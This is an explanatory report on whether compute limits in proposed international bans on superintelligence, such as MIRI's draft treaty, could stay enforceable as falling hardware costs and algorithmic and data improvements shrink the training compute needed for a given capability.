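# How long compute limits could keep superintelligence from being built

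## What a compute limit is and why it might stop working

A compute limit is a legal ceiling on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups have proposed one as the core of an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. AI developers need large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than software or ideas. Nuclear arms control works similarly, with inspectors tracking uranium because they cannot track knowledge.

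In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for such a ban, to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the treaty, says the halt might have to last for decades. Even if states did sign up to a limit on computation, it might not hold that long.

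### Training compute and capability

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, feed the network examples, measure the error in its output, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this process, often for weeks or months. The computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run it afterwards.

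FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast hardware performs it. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Analysts use the H100 as a unit for comparing hardware, so a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents is as fast as 1,000 H100s, whatever brand of chip it contains.

Training compute goes up when developers enlarge the network or train it on more data, and both have improved models in a fairly regular way. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published "scaling laws", curves that relate the FLOP used to train a language model to its error in predicting text it has not seen. Companies train a few small models, fit the curve, and use it to estimate how well a much larger model will do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the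 compute behind the top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. Hardware became cheaper over the same period, but developers' use of it grew faster, so training costs rose sharply (Institute for Law & AI, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*).

The scaling curves have two gaps that matter to anyone designing a ban, and MIRI discusses both in a post defending the numbers in its treaty. First, the curves give a model's prediction error, and someone still has to work out what a model with that error can do in the world. Second, they assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and when researchers improve either, the same FLOP produces a more capable model. So nobody can read off the curves how much training compute a superintelligence would take at a given date. That amount, called the compute requirement, will probably be lower next year.

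### Why chips are the place to start

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. They can, however, estimate the FLOP in a planned run before they begin.

Chips are also easier to control than software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost and send across a border (Anthony Aguirre, *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, 2025). A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs heavy cooling equipment. Its chips also come from a very narrow supply chain, described in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron)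 produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. By monitoring these few firms, governments could track where nearly every new AI chip went and block shipments.

Aguirre himself calls a compute limit a somewhat blunt tool, since compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

### Two thresholds that need each other

A ban can limit compute in two ways. A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run is illegal or needs approval. A cluster threshold is the largest set of chips that anyone may keep outside monitored sites. Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish these two types of limit in *Training Compute Thresholds* because a hardware limit applies to possession, whether or not the owner trains anything.

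MIRI's draft would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who would check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work jointly on a task.

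The connection between the numbers is a simple division:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

At 8-bit precision an H100 reaches about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, and Scher and colleagues assume that a cluster achieves half of that in practice, which they consider optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s, so they would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24.

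Without the cluster threshold, there would be no inspectors to enforce the training threshold. On the same assumptions, a thousand H100s in an unmarked building would reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, and no one would know to check. Without the training threshold, inspectors would know where the big clusters were but have no line between permitted and forbidden uses of them. With both rules, an illegal run would be either slow, because it used a cluster small enough to hide, or visible to inspectors, because it used a larger one.

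The choice of 16 chips was a compromise. A cluster of 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own one, and Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters to become quite difficult below about 100 chips. MIRI concedes that 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The drafters also accept that someone with 16 undeclared chips could reach 10^22 FLOP undetected, because models of that size have so far looked harmless. Their treaty would therefore start close to the limit of what inspectors can enforce, with little room to lower the threshold.

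### The published proposals

The idea of lowering a compute cap over time is older than any of these drafts. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a cap on training compute with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". Later that year, Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture turned the idea into treaty articles. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would place a moratorium on systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, because dangerous AI would need less compute as algorithms improved.

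Two later plans start much higher. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and Aguirre's plan both prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP, and both add limits on speed. Aguirre limits how fast a trained model runs, which does not stop a company from owning a large cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues are less definite. They mention 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite and that would trigger closer scrutiny, although Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists it as a strict limit.

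| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Approval, licence or reporting above | Limits on hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | no number given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of older models) | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | no number given | 10^20 FLOP/s per cluster, as an example |
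| Miotti and colleagues (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | prohibited above 10^19 FLOP/s, licensed above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | models may not run above 10^20 FLOP/s; reporting above 10^18 |

Roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents provide 10^20 FLOP/s, and about 100 provide 10^17. MIRI's threshold for unmonitored hardware is one-sixth of the smaller amount.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4×10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit training either model, while a limit of 10^25 would allow both. Both are roughly two hundred times below Aguirre's limit. MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement estimates that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first being GPT-4.

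MIRI deliberately set its limit below the compute used to train models that already existed. Its post compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake. The team also assumed that a treaty would take one or two years to enter into force, and that better algorithms would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable in that time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for a cap below current levels, since it obliged its signatories to scrap dozens of capital ships. Models trained before the agreement would stay in use, because many of their weights are public and nobody can recall them, but the agreement would limit further training on them to 10^23 FLOP.

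Aguirre has the narrower aim of stopping a runaway to superintelligence. He admits that a compute limit would not prevent powerful human-level systems unless it were quite low, and for those he relies on liability and licensing. So the thousandfold gap between 10^24 and 10^27 partly reflects what each author wants to prevent, and partly how much margin each thinks necessary against an unknown compute requirement. The gap also affects how long each cap would work. If the requirement fell threefold a year, the pace Scher and colleagues take from past trends, it would drop below 10^27 a little over six years before it dropped below 10^24.

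The numbers are counted somewhat differently. Scher and colleagues include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large automated searches over training settings. Aguirre leaves out trial models that people look at and discard. A developer who ran many experiments to get one good model could therefore report quite different totals under the two rules.

Existing law is far milder. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26, as a reader noted in the discussion of MIRI's post. Developers who cross either threshold take on legal duties, but neither law prohibits a training run because of its size.

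### The erosion argument

Almost everyone who proposes a compute limit also expects it to weaken. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that innovation would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and Aguirre expects caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. Lawyers have raised a similar doubt about legal categories based on FLOP, for instance in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026).

The usual remedy is to revise the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that would lower it whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would last thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep it.

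Lowering the training threshold is easy on paper, but someone has to enforce the new limit. If the cluster threshold stays where it is, sixteen hidden chips reach the forbidden total in months instead of years. If the training threshold fell threefold each year, preserving the original two-year delay would mean shrinking the permitted cluster from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one within three years. A year later, the limit would be within the range of ordinary personal computers, since MIRI rates an H100 at three to ten times most consumer hardware. The real situation may be less severe, because MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP as a cautious figure and does not believe that a run of that size would be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025. But the permitted cluster would have to keep shrinking whatever the starting threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a given measure stops working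 its enforcement breaking point.

Laid out in full, the argument that a compute-based ban must eventually fail has six premises and a conclusion.

1. The compute requirement falls. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, and sometimes the gain comes in a jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

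2. Compute gets cheaper. A dollar buys more FLOP/s each year, so a run of a given size needs fewer chips and less money, and fits into a smaller building.

3. The computation need not be concentrated. Developers can increasingly train one model on chips at several sites. The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, noted this weakness in the US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, which tied reporting duties partly to the capacity of single data centres.

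4. No floor stops the fall in time. Some minimum presumably exists, but it may lie below anything that inspectors could police. One commenter on MIRI's post thinks it possible that 10^20 FLOP would suffice for superintelligence, which is about 27 hours of work for a single H100.

5. Enforcement must follow the requirement down. A limit that stays put while the requirement sinks beneath it ends up prohibiting only the wasteful ways of building superintelligence.

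6. Enforcement at the bottom is infeasible or intolerable. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it morally undesirable to try. *Why a research ban*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that measures at that level would fail more quickly as well as being onerous.

7. Therefore the ban does not last. At some date a person or state can build superintelligence with computing power that no feasible and acceptable measure would catch. The argument supplies no date, and a ban intended for ten years could outlive its purpose before premise 4 mattered. MIRI's drafters accept most of this reasoning and direct their answer at premise 1: their treaty also restricts research into more efficient training, in the hope that the requirement will then fall much more slowly.

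## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls range from about 2× to about 60× a year. Part of the spread comes from thin data. The rest exists because researchers measure two different things and call both "algorithmic progress". The faster of the two may not apply to a capability that no model has yet reached.

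### Catch-up and frontier progress

If one developer reaches a certain test score with 10^25 FLOP and another reaches the same score a year later with 10^24, the compute needed for that score has fallen tenfold in a year. This is called catch-up progress. For a capability that some model has already reached, it is the factor by which the least training compute anyone has used to reach it falls each year. Measuring it requires only a release date, a test score and a compute estimate for each model.

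Frontier progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time. Nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on training runs that never took place. For example, measuring how much better the methods of 2025 are than those of 2023 at reaching a new level would require training a far larger model with the 2023 methods. Researchers usually estimate it instead by taking a family of models that share one recipe (the same algorithms and data) but differ in size, plotting capability against compute, and extending the line beyond the largest model. A better recipe gives a second line to the left of the first, and the gap between the lines is the reduction in compute.

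The compute needed for a given capability probably falls faster for developers who are catching up than for those at the frontier. A developer who follows can train on text that the earlier model generated, knows that the goal is attainable, and may have read how the first team reached it. On the other hand, if extra compute adds little capability at the frontier, better methods matter more there.

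### The baseline of 3× a year

The usual starting estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. The paper covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each scored on how well it predicts the next word in one of three standard collections of text.

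Their starting equation is a scaling law in which a model's error has two parts. One part shrinks as the network gets more weights (N), and the other shrinks as it trains on more data (D). They assumed that better methods make a network behave as if N and D were larger than they are, by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date:

error = A ÷ (effective N)^α + B ÷ (effective D)^β

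Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Multiplying the growth factors of effective N and effective D gives the growth in "effective compute", the compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same error.

In the study's preferred version of the model, the compute needed to reach a fixed error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× fall per year, which people round to 3×. The transformer's factor of 7.2 also comes from this study and equals nearly two years of progress at the average pace, though its interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

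The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. It also cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, since both reduce the amount of data a model needs.

Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large, and that the trend is weak evidence that very small models could match much larger ones. The erosion argument relies on extrapolating in that direction, from training runs that fill a data centre to runs that fit in a room.

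The equation also assumes, falsely, that every laboratory has equally good methods on a given date. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, lead author Anson Ho concedes that this objection could be devastating, because correcting for it might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. The review also gives a much wider interval for the 3× figure, 1.5× to 64×, based on updated data.

### Measuring with benchmarks

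Word prediction is far from the abilities that people worry about, and individual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) stop being useful within a year or two because models come to answer nearly every question correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It uses a curve in which a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another.

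They then related capability (C) to training compute (F):

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). Among models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168. At those values, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

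Nearly all the uncertainty comes from k. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differ only in size. They had three, all versions of Meta's open Llama models, with four models in each. Based on the first two families, the compute needed for a given capability falls 5× and 4× a year, and based on the third, it falls 20×. They distrust the third result but found no good reason to discard it, so their overall range is 1× to 50×.

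Other methods give estimates from 2.7× to 20× a year. Estimating k from every model with a known training compute gives the lowest figure, but this method has a known bias. Larger models also tend to be newer and better designed, so it attributes some of the gains from better design to compute. Following the models with the best recipes instead of the highest scores gives 9× a year. A plain regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Searching directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, without using the equation, gives a median of 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

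### Scher's estimate of catch-up

Aaron Scher, first author of MIRI's draft treaty, thought that last method deserved more weight. He applied it to more models in December 2025, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarises his findings.

Scher measured capability with the Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which averages ten widely used benchmarks. He took training compute from Epoch's database, corrected entries that looked wrong, and kept only models whose compute Epoch considered reasonably certain. Eighty models scored at or above the lowest threshold he studied, 5 points. The earliest was GPT-4, from March 2023, and the latest was from September 2025.

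He set thresholds every five points from 5 to 65. For each one, he listed the models that had reached it and kept those that had used less training compute than any earlier model on the list. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of their training compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly fall in training compute for that threshold.

At 20 points, the estimated fall in compute is 8.6× a year, based on eight record-holders. At 30 points it is 17×, based on five of them. At 45 points it is about 30,000×, based on six models released within seven months, and at 50 points it is 2.1×, based on only two models. There is only one record-holder at 65 points, so no rate can be estimated there.

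The median of the twelve slopes is 16× a year, so the compute needed halves every 2.9 months. Scher also took a weighted mean of the logarithms, using weights he chose himself, which were highest for the middle thresholds and zero for those from 50 up. This gives 57×, which he rounds to 60×. The mean depends heavily on the strange result at 45 points, and without that threshold the same weights give about 25×.

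As a check, he compared two models from Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8×10^23, and scored higher. If the compute needed falls 57× a year, an elevenfold saving should take 7.1 months, which is close to the actual gap. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens (word fragments) to complete the index tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and was probably more expensive to run on them.

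After weighing his 60× result against earlier work, Scher expected catch-up progress of about 20× over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. He had previously believed 3×, which he said he should have known was too low because it counted only pre-training.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, disputed the analysis in the discussion below it. He suspected that the result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which many people think reached their scores by using enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. When a trend starts from such a model, the compute needed appears to fall quickly once a more efficient developer matches its score. If so, Scher had not separated catching up with Grok or Llama from catching up with the better-designed models from OpenAI, Anthropic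 or Google.

Scher reran the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16×, and the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×. He had also recalculated each slope leaving out one record-holder at a time, and the compute needed still fell rapidly for most thresholds. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he noted that the drop in the mean was large for what was really one data point.

He also thought the method was unreliable because the slopes varied so widely. They ran from 1.15× a year to 19,400×, depending on which models Scher included, and with Grok 4 in the data some reached numbers like 2.65×10^16. Ho and colleagues mention a case that shows how this happens. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar scores and about a fifth of the training compute, which a naive calculation would turn into a yearly gain of 5^12. Scher replied that he didn't trust any particular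 number, but that even the lower results were mostly above the 3× he used to believe.

Two further objections concern the benchmark scores. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time, so newer models look better for their compute than they are. Newer models are also more often reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They score higher partly because they use more inference compute per answer, so some of the compute has moved from training to use. Scher regards reasoning as genuine progress, much as the transformer was, and thinks the compute needed to run a model matters little if the task is dangerous enough. Scher's approach of counting gains from reasoning is the relevant one for a ban that limits training compute, because moving compute from training to inference weakens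 the limit just as a better algorithm would.

Shah and Scher disagreed less than the argument suggests, since Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up. Like Scher, he also forecast the least training compute of any model that would reach 65 points by 29 September 2026. A year before that date, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached 65.9 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which Epoch estimates took 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train.

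| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied fall over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9×10^23 FLOP | 1.9×10^22 to 1.9×10^24 | 20× |
| Shah | 3×10^23 FLOP | 6×10^22 to 10^24 | about 13× |

Shah added that this target would overstate what he considers real catch-up progress.

The date has now passed, but current index scores cannot be used to check the forecasts because Artificial Analysis has changed its tests. When the index moved to version 4.3 in September 2026, its leading models scored 53. They included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is far stronger than DeepSeek's model of a year earlier, so 65 points on the 2025 scale must correspond to a much lower score today. To judge the forecasts, someone would have to run the old tests on 2026 models trained with little compute and estimate how much compute their training used, which developers often do not disclose. Neither forecaster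 appears to have published such a check. Even a clear result might not have shown which forecast was better, since Shah's interval lies entirely inside Scher's.

A forecaster who works on the AI Futures Model, a quantitative forecast of AI development, later estimated the rate differently, by regressing Epoch's capability index on both training compute and release date. He got about 20× a year from the whole data set, and about the same when he left out distilled models, which are trained on the output of a stronger model. Using only models that set a record for compute efficiency when they came out, he got about 30×. With both filters, he got about 8×.

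Prices offer a rough cross-check. The cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a set of hard science questions has fallen steeply, partly because hardware got cheaper. After excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a fall of 3.22× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. This measures the cost of using a model, not of training it, and Scher took the price data as a small reason to lower his estimate.

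Reviews since then have mostly widened the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites 3× to 60×. In the 2026 review, Anson Ho personally guesses 10× with post-training included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Range |
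|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64×, as later recalculated |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | models at the capability frontier | about 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | later models matched to earlier ones | about 10× | 2–400× |
| MIRI (Scher) | catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× median, 57× weighted mean | 20× (2–200×) as his forecast |
| Regression on Epoch's index | depends on the filter | 20× on all the data | 8–30× |
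| Epoch AI, 2026 review | judgement, all training | 10× | 2–50× |

### Better data and distillation

A rate of 10× a year is hard to explain by changes in algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the rate implies about a millionfold gain in efficiency between them. Epoch AI describes the two models' algorithms as not very different, so something else must account for much of the gain.

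Better data is a large part of why the compute needed for a given capability falls. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter and balance their data carefully, pay experts to write it, and generate a growing share with other models. The most extreme version is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and used 3% of its training compute, a more than thirtyfold reduction. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Every estimate that counts only the smaller model's final training run has the same gap.

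*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026, tries to separate the sources of improvement in LLMs. Its author, who says he has no experience training them, estimates that all changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have together given less than a 10× improvement, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer itself and the right settings for it. The largest contribution, perhaps 2× to 3×, comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each word. Five other well-known refinements add less than 1.5× together.

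The essay checks this against nanochat, a small project by Andrej Karpathy that reproduces GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The author tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to tuning code to the hardware, and 8 to better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is about 100× in seven years, or a little under 2× a year. Nobody has verified the breakdown, and GPT-2 is weak by present standards, but in this example data appears to have contributed more than algorithms.

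The same essay argues that an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, which put progress at about 4× a year, may involve double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, their utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, and an analyst may then count the extra chips as well. Better utilisation lets a given cluster finish a training run sooner but does not change the number of FLOP in the run, so it weakens the cluster threshold but not the training threshold.

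Another part of the measured gain may come from growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older network design, at different sizes. In runs of 10^15 FLOP the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same error, and in runs of 3×10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less. Because the advantage grows with size, a field that has switched to transformers will show efficiency gains every year as it trains larger models, even if it invents nothing new. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the combined gain from this and later changes exceeds 20,000×. Most of it comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 correction to the balance between network size and data.

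Gundlach and colleagues ran these experiments at no more than 10^18 FLOP, so their result at 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar split. Of a 6,930× gain between 2012 and 2023, it attributes 2,700× to changes whose value depends on scale, which leaves about 2.6× for everything else, or roughly 9% a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes more generally that estimates from a period of rapid compute growth may overstate software progress by including gains that only the extra compute made possible. However, compute growth cannot explain all the gains, because capabilities have kept improving in the past year while training compute grew little. Ho's review attributes this mainly to better data.

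### Which rate applies to a ban

The choice of rate matters a lot because the reductions compound. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, it falls about 240-fold over five years. At 6× a year it falls about 7,800-fold, and at 20× a year it falls 3.2 million-fold.

The first superintelligence cannot be distilled from an earlier one. A note in Ho's review explains that if the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but does not make 10^25 FLOP yield a higher capability than before. The first team to build a superintelligence would also have no proof that one can be built and no published account of how someone else did it. So a rate measured from developers catching up to existing capabilities, such as Scher's 16× to 60×, probably overstates how fast the compute needed for the first superintelligence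 falls. Scher said that he was estimating catch-up, not progress at the frontier.

It is less clear how much distillation inflates measured progress. Leaving out distilled models generally does not lower the estimates sharply, as it should if distillation explained most of the rapid progress. Ho and colleagues got about 6× without distilled models and about 5× with them. In the later regression, the first filter changed the estimate very little, and only the combination of filters brought it down to 8×. This evidence is weak, because companies rarely say which models they distilled or trained on text from other models, so some models classed as undistilled are probably misclassified.

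The frontier rate may be higher than the old baseline of 3×, which leaves out post-training. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain of about 10× on some science and mathematics tests, and researchers could find more gains of this kind during a ban. But tuning models to benchmarks inflates the measured gains, and gains that depend on scale would be smaller for anyone limited to small training runs.

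Catch-up rates would still matter to a ban in one important case, where companies train a catastrophically dangerous model before the ban begins. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a more dangerous successor, for example by automating AI research. Once such a model exists, followers no longer have to reach that capability for the first time. They can copy the model if its weights are public, or train a smaller one on its output, and the compute they need falls at the catch-up rate. Scher argues that developers will use one model to train the next by default, and therefore sees no reason to leave distilled models out of a catch-up estimate.

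Under a ban, the compute needed to match the best models that existed when it began would therefore probably fall quickly, while the compute needed to surpass them would fall more slowly. For the slower fall, roughly 3× to 10× a year fits the evidence best, with 6× as a reasonable middle value. Scher's 20× suits the faster fall, but only while developers who are catching up have a stronger model to learn from. All of these numbers come from years when companies were free to do the research and to train larger models every year, and a ban would restrict both.

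## Whether a ban would slow the progress that undermines it

If a ban stopped AI companies from hiring freely, buying more chips each year and studying whatever they liked, the compute needed for a given capability would probably fall more slowly. How much more slowly would depend on which inputs researchers rely on most. They need colleagues, training data, compute for experiments and, increasingly, stronger models to learn from, and a ban would take away some of these far more completely than others.

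### Experiments on a small budget

Researchers usually have to test a new training method to know whether it works, and testing takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates the total FLOP of the experiments in the paper that introduced it and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

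About half of the improvements would have been possible even with total FLOP capped at GPT-2's training compute, or with hardware capped at eight H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would leave twice that many H100s unmonitored. The transformer paper used about 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. Sixteen H100s could repeat all its experiments in about an hour.

Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no FLOP to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of them still needed a lot of hardware at once. Developing ZeRO, a method for splitting a large network across many machines, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

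Barnett counted only published experiments, so the count omits failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. But the researchers had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could use smaller models, stop unpromising runs early or run the same chips for longer. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Experiments have become more expensive, though. Excluding improvements that needed almost no FLOP, the compute used for each one grew about 2.5× a year, while hardware got cheaper by only about 1.3× a year. If compute use kept growing at this rate until 2028, the median improvement would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, roughly sixty times the size of the largest cluster MIRI's proposal would leave unmonitored. However, the trend may reflect how much compute researchers could afford more than how much they needed.

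### From small models to large ones

A discovery made on 16 chips matters to a ban mainly if it also works in a much larger run. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, divides improvements into two kinds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest article for Epoch AI. Compute-independent improvements help at any size, while compute-dependent ones help little or even do harm until the model is large.

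Josephson and his colleagues tested several improvements on a cut-down GPT-2 with 165 million weights. For each, they measured how much extra compute the unimproved model would need to reach the same error. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5×. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training at that size, although it became important once models were large enough to run short of memory. For the transformer, Josephson cites a gain of 10× to 50× at large scale. He guesses that compute-dependent improvements account for about 99% of all the gains so far.

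If that is right, people confined to small clusters would keep finding modest improvements and miss most of the big ones. The evidence is thin, since Gundlach and colleagues tested one small model and otherwise sorted improvements by reading the literature. The transformer also fits the argument badly. Its inventors needed very little compute, and it beat the older design even in the team's small runs, so researchers with small budgets could have seen its advantage.

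Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, but it still trained DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier model, with 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with about 31 million for Llama 3.1-405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the paper behind Josephson's article, concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving. But a ban would be far stricter than those controls. DeepSeek-V3's final training run alone would have taken about twenty years on 16 of the chips DeepSeek used.

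*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a different objection. It points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone can run has fallen for ten years. If researchers needed such experiments, progress should have slowed, and it has not. Josephson replies that the experiments leading companies now call small use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to spot improvements that depend on scale. MIRI's treaty would make experiments of that size illegal outside monitored sites, so a ban could slow research even though the recent shortage of near-frontier experiments has not.

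### Fewer researchers

The staff of leading AI companies has grown by about 2.3× a year since late 2022, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research centre GovAI. Companies need much of that growth just to keep progress from slowing, because new ideas get harder to find. For example, researchers can remove duplicate text from their training data only once, and the next improvement takes more work.

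Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 5.7 times. This kind of relationship also gives a rough idea of what would happen if hiring stopped:

efficiency ∝ (total research to date)^r

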